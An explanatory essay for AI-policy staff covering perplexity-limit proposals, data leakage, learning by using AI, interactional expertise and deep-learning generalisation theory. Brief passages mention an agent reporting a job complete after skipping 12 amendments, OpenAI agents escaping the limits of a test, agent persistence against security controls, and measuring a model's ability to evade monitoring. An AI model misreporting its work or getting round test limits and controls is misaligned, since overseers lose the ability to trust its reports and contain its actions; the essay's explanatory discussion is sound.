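The later stage of training also takes a growing share of the compute. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says that on balance reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining. His example is the model Beam, whose developer pretrained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips of the same type. Reinforcement learning therefore used at least 70% more chip time than pretraining.

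Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the score by changing their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) had made a similar point two days earlier in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They argued that developers could surely build an extremely capable model without using the letter Z, and that this model would be terrible at predicting text containing a Z.

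Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.70, inside Pachocki's range for new capabilities. Its developer then makes it assign a probability of one in a million to one correct token in every hundred. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.83. Judged by average loss, the model would now look weaker than the one that began producing major results in mathematics.

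Kaplan thinks a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one company's software treats "watermark" as a single token and its model gives that token a probability of 1/4. The loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4. Another company's software splits the word into "water" and "mark", and its model gives each part a probability of 1/2. The probability of getting the whole word right is still 1/4, but the average loss per token is 0.693 and the perplexity is 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes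 "common limits" for training, but*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic do differ in this way. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so a naive comparison would put its models much closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely fix this. The companies would also need to use the same test text, and somebody would have to keep it secret so that nobody trained on it.

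Pachocki had anticipated part of this in his essay, where he admits that scores are hard to compare across companies and miss advances outside pretraining, and proposes other measurements alongside perplexity. So the two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions.

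Even an honest limit on perplexity might slow progress less than people expect. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability rose about 52% as fast among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity as among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, the limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen and his co-authors think such a limit would still be good, though less good than other proposals for slowing down.

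Someone who had just finished a deep-learning course could probably follow the arithmetic and might think to ask about tokens. But they could easily miss the most serious objection, because it concerns a stage of training that many courses leave out. A non-specialist who had only read a good description of how companies train a model, and knew that pretraining comes first, could have raised that objection without calculating anything.

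### Leaked test data

The other idea worth following in full is the split between training and test data, because it is simple to state but easy to get wrong. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan showed how badly it can go wrong in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023).

One of their cases was research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, to estimate where wars were likely to break out. Several newer papers reported that complex machine-learning models did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan reran the analyses and found data leakage, meaning that the models had used information that wouldn't be available in real use. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do meaningfully better than logistic regression.

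Part of the problem was missing data. Records for poor or unstable countries have many gaps, and researchers often fill them with estimates based on the rest of the data. This is legitimate if they set the test data aside first, but if they fill in the whole data set at once, the estimates in the test data can reflect the outcomes the model is supposed to predict.

Suppose the figure for economic growth is missing for 100 country-years (one country in one year) in the test set, and wars broke out in ten of them. The gap-filling software has the war data for all 100. In the complete records, growth tends to be lower when a war starts, so the software fills in −4% for the ten and +2% for the other 90. A flexible model trained on data filled in this way can learn that figures near −4% go with wars. It then "predicts" all ten wars from figures derived from the wars themselves. Nobody forecasting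 next year's wars would have those figures. A simpler method is usually less able to pick up odd patterns like this, so the error also creates a false gap in accuracy between the two methods.

Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, including medicine and software engineering, and counted 294 affected papers. By 2024 their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The totals show that trained researchers often make this mistake and that reviewers miss it. They don't measure the share of all research affected, because they depend on which fields people have checked.

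Officials meet the same problem when they buy software. If a company says its system correctly identifies 95% of fraudulent benefit claims, an official can ask when the company set aside its test data and what it had done to the data before then. The official can also ask whether all the information in the test would be available when a real claim is decided. A system that "predicts" fraud partly from whether an investigator opened a file is using a sign that someone already suspected fraud.

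The problem also affects language models. A benchmark's tasks may be on the web and therefore in the training data, so a high score can partly reflect memorization. OpenAI's perplexity figures are reliable only if the company kept its test code out of training. The company admits that it had little test code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of its curve could be an artefact of measurement.

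A course teaches people to ask about leakage but doesn't enable them to find it. The civil-war papers were written by researchers who knew far more than any introductory course covers, and Kapoor and Narayanan had to go through the papers' code and data to find the leakage. They proposed that researchers fill in a standard form explaining why their results are free of leakage. A non-specialist can ask a supplier for something similar and pass the answers to someone who can check them.

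### What a shorter course could keep

Leonie's three months are a lot to ask of someone with a job. If "almost full-time" means 30 hours a week, she spent nearly 400 hours. A staffer who could spare five hours a week would need about a year and a half, and any bill that prompted them to learn would probably have passed or failed by then.

She also spent two of her three months on preparation. The statistics was clearly useful, because she used it in her own research and it made equations less frightening. She doesn't mention any comparable use for the programming, although it may have helped her with Ng's exercises. Understanding perplexity or leaked test data doesn't require code, backpropagation or knowledge of image networks, or any mathematics beyond averages, logarithms and some basic probability.

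A course of perhaps 25 hours could therefore keep most of what matters for policy:

- loss and perplexity, with the sums done by hand, and one step of gradient descent;
- training and test data, overfitting, and several examples of leakage to find;
- tuning, taught as a reason to distrust the best of many scores;
- tokens and attention, without the matrix algebra;
- some statistics, mainly chance variation and false alarms;
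- the stages after pretraining, which a standard course is likely to neglect.

One coding exercise would be worth keeping. Students would run a prepared program twice, once with a leak and once without, and see the test score fall the second time. They wouldn't have to write any code. The 25 hours is a guess, and nobody seems to have compared a course like this with a full one, or with the overviews that Leonie thought contained most of what she needed.

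The full course still makes sense for people who expect to read machine-learning papers regularly, such as a think-tank researcher who specialises in testing. 80,000 Hours reports that policy organisations are short of staff who can do that. Leonie also valued the impression the course gave her of how machine-learning people work and think, which would help anyone who deals with engineers every week. For everyone else, it is probably better to start with the overviews and learn the rest when a particular problem requires it, as Leonie did when she looked up calculus only after getting stuck.

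## The view that using and building with AI teaches most

When Leonie spent a month learning Python in about 2021, no chatbot could write it for her or explain her mistakes. Chatbots now do both, so a non-specialist can build small things from the first day. Some policy people think building this way teaches more than a course does. Their main reason is that models change every few months, so a paper or lecture may describe systems that people no longer use.

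Brundage ranks experimenting above every other technical skill. He says people who try new systems themselves are better placed to see which questions are about to matter, and so to avoid publishing too early or too late. Outsiders can do this without inside information by spending more time than other people finding out what a system can do, and by comparing safeguards between products or over time on one product.

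Nicklas Berild Lundblad and Richard Allen (2026), who host a podcast on regulating technology, go further and want policy people to get comfortable with the command line, where a user types instructions directly to the computer. They suggest a 30-minute lesson on it from a chatbot, then about 20 hours of Python, spent mostly on learning to read code, since a model can write it. They also suggest downloading a small open-weight model and running it on a laptop, which costs nothing per request and keeps the data private. They think a few days with these tools would transform how someone thinks about regulating AI.

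They also advise building simple tools, such as a system for monitoring parliament, instead of buying them. Suppose a staffer wants an alert whenever a committee publishes an amendment that mentions AI. She starts by writing down exactly what she needs, which may be harder than it sounds because she has to decide whether terms like "automated decision" count. Then she has a chatbot look up the current instructions for the parliament's data service and asks it to write a program. The first version will probably fail. She pastes in the error message, tells the chatbot bluntly when it is wrong, and starts a new conversation if it keeps repeating a mistake. By the end she has a useful tool and has seen a model write working code in seconds, then get a date format wrong four times in a row.

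### The dispute in Congress

Otterbein, Solender and Kight reported in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (September 2026) that more than two dozen members of Congress and governors had told Axios they didn't use AI or had rarely used it. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, replied "Heavens no". Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, didn't think he had ever used it. These answers are consistent with the Penta Group survey, in which most respondents used AI daily, because two dozen politicians are a small group and the survey included staff.

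Senator John Hickenlooper was astonished that any senator didn't use AI. "I use it for everything!" he said. Senator Jim Banks said that experience of using AI helps as Congress begins to legislate on it. A Republican senator who didn't want to be named complained that lack of use had helped produce a knee-jerk hostility to AI among several colleagues.

Senator Tim Kaine disagreed. He said he had read a lot about AI, trusted his own judgement more than the technology's, and didn't need to use it to write laws about it. Pallone later sent a statement comparing regulating AI without using it to regulating heroin without taking it.

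Age explains less of this than the headline implies. Hickenlooper is 74, the same age as Pallone, and Representative Don Beyer, who is 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Kentucky's governor, Andy Beshear, is 48 and uses little AI beyond the summaries in Google searches.

Pallone's comparison works for some bills. A member deciding whether companies may offer romantic chatbots to children needs to know what has happened to children who used them, and an evening with a chatbot would add little. The comparison works less well when a law's wording depends on what current systems do, because an AI product, unlike heroin, can change between a bill's first draft and the vote.

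The only use of AI Kaine knew well was a tool that summarises email chains, and he said it often got them wrong. He may well be right, but that tool is a poor guide to systems that can work on a piece of software for hours. A little accidental contact with AI could even leave someone worse informed than no contact would, because people tend to trust what they have seen for themselves.

### What an agent shows its user

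A March 2026 memo approved Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for official Senate work, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. Staff had been limited to research, evaluation and non-sensitive data since 2023, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. NPR reported that Senate offices may use chatbots but not more advanced tools, which presumably rules out agents.

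That is a significant gap in what staff can learn at work. The Senate's version of Copilot can't access an office's files or email, so it works only with what the user puts in the prompt. A staffer might paste in an amendment and get a summary, and if the summary is wrong, it does no harm until somebody relies on it.

Suppose she instead asks an agent to put every amendment to a bill into a spreadsheet. The agent opens the legislature's website and finds that the download link is broken. It tries another page, writes a short program to collect the text, runs it and saves the result. The record of its steps shows her things she couldn't have seen with a chatbot, such as which files and websites the agent could reach, what it did when something blocked it, and whether it asked before acting. She might also discover that it skipped 12 amendments that were scanned images and still reported the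 job as complete.

Many of the newer policy questions are about these things. British MPs have asked about the OpenAI agents that escaped the limits of a test. They would find the episode less mysterious if they had watched an agent get round a broken link. The same persistence becomes dangerous when the obstacle is a security control. A staffer who can't use agents at work could try one at home on public documents, with an account that can't access her email.

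### Understanding a field without practising it

Kaine and Hickenlooper are on opposite sides of an old argument about whether a person can understand an activity without doing it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that people become experts through practice. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) that people can gain expertise without practice, through long immersion in conversation with practitioners. They call this interactional expertise and contrast it with the contributory expertise of people who do the work.

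They argue that a language of tennis can exist only if some people play tennis, but that an individual can learn the language, including what players know about the practice, by talking to players without ever playing. In its strongest form, the claim is that such a person could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses only language, though they wouldn't necessarily be able to play.

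Collins and Evans test this with an imitation game, based on the parlour game that also inspired Alan Turing's test for machines:

1. A judge who belongs to a group, such as sighted people, writes some questions.
2. Another member of the group answers them naturally.
3. An outsider answers them while pretending to belong.
4. The judge reads both sets of answers, without names, and says which came from the real member.

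The judge should find it hard to tell the outsider from a group member if the outsider has spent years in conversation with the group. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports this result for people well socialised in a group's language, and reports that judges could pick out people who weren't. In later games, blind people passed as sighted much more easily than sighted people passed as blind, as expected, because blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives. One judge asked how precisely a person can see whether a tennis ball has touched the line. A blind participant replied that players are rarely in line with it, and that even a line judge couldn't detect a gap of one millimetre.

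### A sociologist among physicists

Collins also took the test himself. Since 1972 he had been studying the physicists who look for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. He went to nearly all their conferences and workshops from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and talked physics with them over meals. Collins explains in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016) that he couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors.

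In the test, which *Nature* reported in 2006, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions by email. Collins answered them, and so did a second physicist in the field. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

Collins tried again in 2015, after several years of much less contact with the field. He answered eight questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists and astronomers from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked each answer from 1 to 4, for a maximum of 32. The gravitational-wave physicists who took the test averaged 27, and Collins got 25. The other physicists and astronomers averaged 19, barely ahead of the social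 scientists on 17, so scientific training in a neighbouring field helped little. When two social scientists with no connection to the subject marked the same answers, every group scored between 17 and 20.

Collins thinks he had forgotten more than his score of 25 suggests. One question was why a future detector should go underground. He was sure the physicists had it wrong, because he remembered that the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by wind and air density. That had been the accepted view a decade earlier, but physicists had since found the effect to be small and had come to worry more about faint ripples in the ground.

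Collins had also lost track of the people. He saved emails that 45 people sent in the first two days after a major detection in 2015. He roughly knew 20 of them, and guesses that a few years earlier he would have known 40. Knowledge of the people in a field is easy to underrate. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that an outsider could have taken for a Nobel Prize candidate. When Collins asked around, he found that nobody else in the field had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility through earlier claims. A newcomer who had learned the subject only from papers could not have known this.

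For AI policy, this supports Jamie B's advice to make friends with engineers, though Collins did far more than have a few conversations over coffee. He needed about ten years, and what he learned went out of date once he stopped going to meetings. AI changes faster than gravitational-wave detectors, so an adviser who left an AI company two years ago may be confidently wrong, as Collins was.

### Criticisms

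The main critics are Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former student of Collins and Evans, and his co-author Lima. They argue that all deep understanding depends on practice, and that there is no example of someone who learned a field purely through talk. Collins himself had visited the detectors.

Collins and Evans reply in *A thousand words is worth a picture* (2016) that such visits are helpful but not necessary. A visitor to a detector sees miles of concrete covers, some steel tubes and screens that even Collins mostly can't read. The visits mattered because the physicists were there. Collins once told the project manager of the American detector that stray light couldn't be causing the noise in a Japanese one, because its tube could be knocked without changing the signal. The manager changed his mind on hearing this, without knocking the tube himself, and Collins can't remember whether he had ever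 knocked it.

That is a good answer about visits, but the strong claim remains unproven. Collins and Evans admit that it is hard to test. A person who fails the game may have had too little conversation, and a person who passes may have learned something by watching. Even the blind participants, their best case, could see in early childhood.

Ribeiro and Lima also point out that the result of a game depends partly on how good the judge's questions are, and Collins and Evans accept this. This is a serious weakness in a test with seven questions. The outsider also succeeds by giving plausible answers to questions that practitioners think of asking, so the game can't show whether the outsider would notice a problem nobody had yet discussed.

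Other critics find the category too loose. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) finds inconsistencies and needless vagueness in how Collins and Evans use their terms. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins puts activists, journalists, sociologists and some science administrators on the same level. This matters in policy work because a lobbyist and a reporter may both sound fluent after very different amounts of time with engineers.

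Even so, the tests are hard to reconcile with the view that only practice teaches. Collins and Evans say that a criminologist can understand crime without stealing or murdering, which is close to Pallone's point about heroin. But criminologists spend years studying evidence and talking with people who know about crime, and nothing in Pallone's statement suggests that he has done the equivalent for AI.

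A staffer could learn more about how companies make models from long conversations with engineers than from using a chatbot, which isn't the same as practising machine learning. But engineers also have to experiment to find out how a new model behaves, and in the weeks after its release there may be no settled expert opinion for her to draw on.

### Learning while AI does the work

Lundblad and Allen assume that people will learn as they build, even if a model writes most of the code. The best evidence on this is discouraging. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional software developers. They all knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do other work while waiting for a task to finish.

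Each participant had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. The others had no AI help. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

The group with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on average. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The Decoder reports averages of around 50% with AI and 65% without. The chatbot didn't make people significantly faster either, although everyone with it finished the second task and four of the 26 people without it didn't.

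Screen recordings showed that the results depended heavily on how people used the chatbot:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it find and check errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
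| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The groups are tiny. People also chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been better learners to begin with. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the people with no AI, in roughly the same time.

This complicates Lundblad and Allen's advice to let the model do most of the work while the human reads the code and checks its quality. In the trial, the chatbot group fell behind least on reading code and most on debugging, which is the skill a checker needs. Shen and Tamkin think the other group got better at debugging by running into more errors and solving them alone. They expect agents to harm learning more than chatbots do, because chatbot users at least have to think about what to ask.

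The participants were all programmers, so the trial may not apply to a lawyer in a ministry. A study by Wiles and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite, is closer to that case. It found that AI gave non-technical consultants new abilities in data science, but that they lost these abilities when they no longer had access to the AI.

Software designed for teaching may do better. *AI Cosmos* (2026) tested such a system in a study based on the bar exam for American lawyers. Learners gained about 0.56 standard deviations more from it than from a plain assistant, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 1.05. Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was smaller, at 0.34, and could have been due to chance. People may therefore get some of the benefit by telling an ordinary chatbot to teach and not just answer.

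None of these studies measured how much people learn about AI itself by experimenting, which is what policy people most need from it. The staffer who lets an agent build her amendment tracker may learn almost no Python but still get a much better idea of what agents can do. That seems likely, and a trial could easily check it. Half of a group of staffers could use an agent for a month, and then the whole group could predict which of 30 new tasks it would complete.

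### Anecdotes and outdated beliefs

One objection is that personal use produces anecdotes about one product. Hickenlooper uses AI for everything in his work as a senator, but he can't tell from that work how the company trained the model, whether it would help someone plan a cyberattack, or what the company's unreleased models can do. Heavy users may also grow fond of a product, which is awkward for a legislator who oversees the company that makes it.

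But one case can be enough to correct a mistaken belief, and in AI policy many mistaken beliefs are just out of date. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023 and got invented court cases might draft a bill assuming AI is useless for legal research. Half an hour with a current model would at least make them doubt that. Reading could correct the belief too, but only if they suspected it was out of date. Collins discovered his mistake about underground detectors because he had to mark other people's answers, and trying a new model can likewise show policy people a mistake they weren't looking for.

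Anecdotes are much weaker evidence of how often something happens. Lundblad and Allen's best exercise addresses this by having people give a model the same prompt hundreds of times to see how much its answers vary by chance. Suppose a model gives the right deadline for registering to vote 97% of the time. A staffer who asks it ten times, in a new conversation each time, has a 74% chance of seeing no mistakes. If she sees none, she may tell her boss in good faith that the model works. If she uses a short program to ask 300 times, she should see about nine wrong answers. She can then run the same program on a rival product or the next version and compare the error rates.

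She would still know the error rate for only one question in one wording. A voter who asks in Spanish, or mentions that they just moved, might get wrong answers far more often.

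## What research on generalisation has found

A staffer who has measured a model's error rate in English still has to guess what it will be in Spanish. Over the past decade, researchers have learned a good deal about how models perform on new inputs that resemble the training data, but they know much less about performance on inputs that don't.

### The generalisation gap

The generalisation gap is a model's error on test data minus its error on training data. If a network mislabels 2% of the photos it trained on and 9% of new ones, the gap is 7 percentage points, or 0.07. A small gap means that the training error is a fair guide to the error on new data, but the model may still be bad. A program that guesses at random between ten labels is wrong about 90% of the time on both training photos and new ones, so its gap is close to zero.

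Nearly all the theory assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate this with a market shopper who has tried some mangoes and wants to predict from colour and softness whether the next one is good. The theory treats every mango, tasted or not, as a random draw from the same supply. If the stall then switches to a variety that stays green when ripe, the shopper's rule may fail on most of the fruit, even though the gap measured last month was small. Researchers call inputs like the new mangoes out-of-distribution.

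### The classical bound

For new inputs of the same kind, classical theory puts an upper limit, or bound, on the gap. If training chooses from a finite set of possible models, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

- *H* is the set of models that training could produce, and |*H*| is the number of models in it.
- *n* is the number of training examples.
- δ is the chance of the bound failing that people are willing to accept, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence.
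- ln is the natural logarithm.

The number of models matters because the more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one does well on the examples by luck. If someone picks a single model before seeing any data, the examples are a fair test of it. The chance that its error on them is more than ε below its error on new data is at most *e*^(−2*n*ε²). But training picks a model because it does well on the examples, so it may pick one that did well only by luck. A developer who tests 20 versions and reports the best score has the same problem. With |*H*| candidates, the chance that at least one model's error is too low by more than ε is at most |*H*|*e*^(−2*n*ε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

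With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the bound for a single model is about 0.005, or half a percentage point. For 1,000 candidates it is still only 0.01. Now take a network with a million parameters, each of which is either 0 or 1. There are 2^1,000,000 possible networks, and the logarithm of that number is about 693,147. The bound is

√((693,147 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 2.6

Error cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about the network. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take about 35 million images even at one bit per parameter, and real networks use far more bits than that.

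Other classical results also cover infinite sets of models, because they replace the number of models with a measure of how flexibly the set can fit arbitrary labels. They lead to the same textbook advice to keep the set small or to accept a worse fit to the training data in return for a simpler model. By that standard, large neural networks should have performed poorly on new data.

### Networks that learned random labels

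The classical account could still be right if training never reaches most of the possible networks, because the set that matters would then be small. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. The researchers replaced every training label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled a truck and no pattern connected the photos to their labels. They then trained the same networks in the same way as before.

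The results for one of them, a version of the Inception network with 1.65 million parameters, were:

| Training labels | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0% | 14.25% | 14.25 points |
| Random | 0% | 90.22% | 90.22 points |

The network memorised the random labels perfectly, and training took only modestly longer. Networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a network learned 95% of about a million random labels.

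This was a serious problem for the classical account. The set of possible networks, the training method and the number of images were the same in both rows of the table. A bound that depends only on those things must allow for a gap of 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was 14 points with true labels. The results also showed that training could reach networks that weren't simple.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions. One such technique, weight decay, keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. The Inception network got 89% of test images right with weight decay and randomly cropped images, and 86% without either, so regularisation helped but wasn't the main reason the network worked.

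### Double descent

In the textbook account, test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows, falling at first and then rising as the model starts to overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, studied models larger than those the curve covers. In one experiment, they trained simple models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, varied the number of adjustable features, and measured the test error.

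The error on new digits fell and then rose, as the textbooks predict. It peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training example and was useless on new digits. With more features, the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues also found this pattern, called double descent, in small neural networks and in methods based on decision trees.

Their explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially one way to fit all the data, even if that fit is contorted. A larger model has many ways, and their method picked the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. In their example, which fitted a curve through ten points, the overall size of the coefficients fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

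Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the effect in modern networks. They varied network size, training time, the number of examples and the share of wrong labels. Test error peaked where a network could only just fit its training data. Training a large network for longer could make the error fall, rise and fall again. More data sometimes hurt too. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak to models of their size. Wrong labels made all these effects stronger.

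Double descent may matter less for today's language models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how these models improve with size, possibly because common practices such as stopping training early remove it. Counting parameters may also be a poor way to measure a network's complexity. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on test data, and finds that this number falls as the network grows beyond the peak in test error.

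### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found a surprising result from training a model for longer, whereas the surprise in double descent usually comes from making a model bigger. They trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, which works like a clock, here with 97 hours. The network trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. Each number was just a symbol, so the network was given no information about which numbers were larger or next to each other.

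The model got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. On the other half of the problems, which were not used in training, it showed very little progress until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Anyone who had stopped training at step 50,000 would have concluded that the model had only memorised the answers.

Power and colleagues then varied the amount of training data and the training method. In a similar task, when the network trained on 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the typical time to generalise by 40–50%. Weight decay more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes to the training method. The network never generalised on one of their formulas, even when it trained on 95% of the table.

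In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. Their network did addition as if on a clock with 113 hours. On an ordinary clock, you can add 5 to 9 by turning the hour hand five steps on from 9, which ends at 2. The network similarly turned each number into positions on several circles and added the angles. Its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers deleted the five frequencies it used for this, but it did slightly better than the intact network when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies instead.

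They could then track how the method developed during training. The network first memorised the training answers, then gradually built the rotation method while the memorised answers still spoiled its results on new problems. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised part, and test accuracy rose sharply. The jump had gradual causes that they could measure beforehand, but they could design the measurements only because they already knew what the network would learn.

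Researchers have since made grokking look less unusual, but they haven't agreed on its cause. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, one of the simplest methods in statistics. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that it occurs in a form of linear regression with weight decay, and calculated limits on the delay before the model generalises. They also showed that changing the training settings can lengthen or remove this delay.

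The role of weight decay in grokking is still unclear. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also analyses grokking without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

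### Wilson's argument

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University thinks his colleagues have made too much of random labels and double descent. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that understanding deep learning doesn't require rethinking generalisation, "and it never did". He says that decades-old theory already covers these results, as long as it gives more weight to simple solutions.

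In this version of the theory, someone gives every possible model *h* a weight *P*(*h*) before seeing the data. The weights add up to 1 or less. The bound for whichever model training produces is then

gap ≤ √((ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

If all the weights are equal, *P*(*h*) is 1/|*H*| and the bound is the same as the classical one. Wilson instead bases the weight on how far a computer can compress the model, like compressing a file. A model that compresses to *k* bits gets a weight of roughly 2^−*k*, so each extra bit halves the weight.

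Take the network with a million one-bit parameters again, and suppose that after training its parameters follow enough of a pattern to compress to 5,000 bits. Then ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is about 3,466, and the bound is

√((3,466 + 3) / 100,000) ≈ 0.19

If the network gets 3% of its training images wrong, its error on new images of the same kind is at most about 22%, with 95% confidence. The bound now depends on the network that training found, though the set of possible networks is as large as before.

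The same calculation explains the result with random labels. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels, with ten options for each, has to store them somehow, which takes about 166,000 bits. Its bound is about 1.07, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. That is the right result, because the network was useless on new images.

Wilson reproduces much of this behaviour without a neural network. He fits data with a very flexible curve, a polynomial of order 150, and penalises the higher-order terms more heavily. The curve follows a simple pattern when the data have one, and fits every point when the data are pure noise. He also says double descent isn't new, since researchers described it in 1989. He argues that error falls a second time because, as a network grows, simple solutions make up a larger share of the settings that fit the data. A larger network can therefore take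 up less space after training and compression than a smaller one.

The 5,000-bit figure is only an illustration, but bounds of this type can be informative for real networks. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters, which holds with at least 95% confidence.

An easier way to find out how well a network does on more photos of the same kind is to test it on photos that played no part in training. For 10,000 such photos, the single-model formula gives a margin of about 0.012. Wilson's bound is more useful for explaining why the network learned something general.

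For language models the bounds are much looser. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) calculates a bound for Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Guessing uniformly among all the tokens in its vocabulary would give a loss of 18.0 bits per token. The measured loss was 6.4 bits, and the bound was 13.6. In terms of perplexity, the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing between 86 tokens, but the bound guaranteed only that it was no worse than someone choosing between about 12,000. Researchers are extending this work to later stages of training, as in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). However, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still describes meaningful bounds for large language models as "notoriously difficult" to obtain.

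### Agreement and disagreement

Few researchers now think that counting parameters shows whether a model will overfit. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curve *y* = sin(α*x*), which has only one parameter, α, but can fit sets of points of any size if α is large enough to make it wiggle fast.

The idea that deep learning somehow favours simple solutions also has wide support. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this an important principle in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, and say the challenge is to specify how it works in networks. Wilson agrees that this part is unfinished, and calls it an open question why larger models seem to favour compressible solutions more strongly.

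Researchers disagree about how much the training method contributes to generalisation. Many think gradient descent steers networks towards solutions that generalise. Wilson doubts that it plays a major role. He points to experiments in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fit the data, and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. *Deep lifts* (2026) takes a similar position, claiming in its subtitle that networks can generalise "even with the dumbest optimizer". Simon and colleagues, by contrast, expect a close study of the training process to explain why networks generalise.

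Sterkenburg and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a solution's simplicity may not explain why it works on new data. The weighted bound holds for any choice of weights, but it is small only if the models that fit the data are also short, which depends on the data. A model's length also depends on the coding scheme, and a scheme could be invented in which a tidy model takes a million bits and a messy one takes ten. They consider several reasons why simple solutions might work on new data, including that the world itself is simple and that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it, but they don't endorse any of them.

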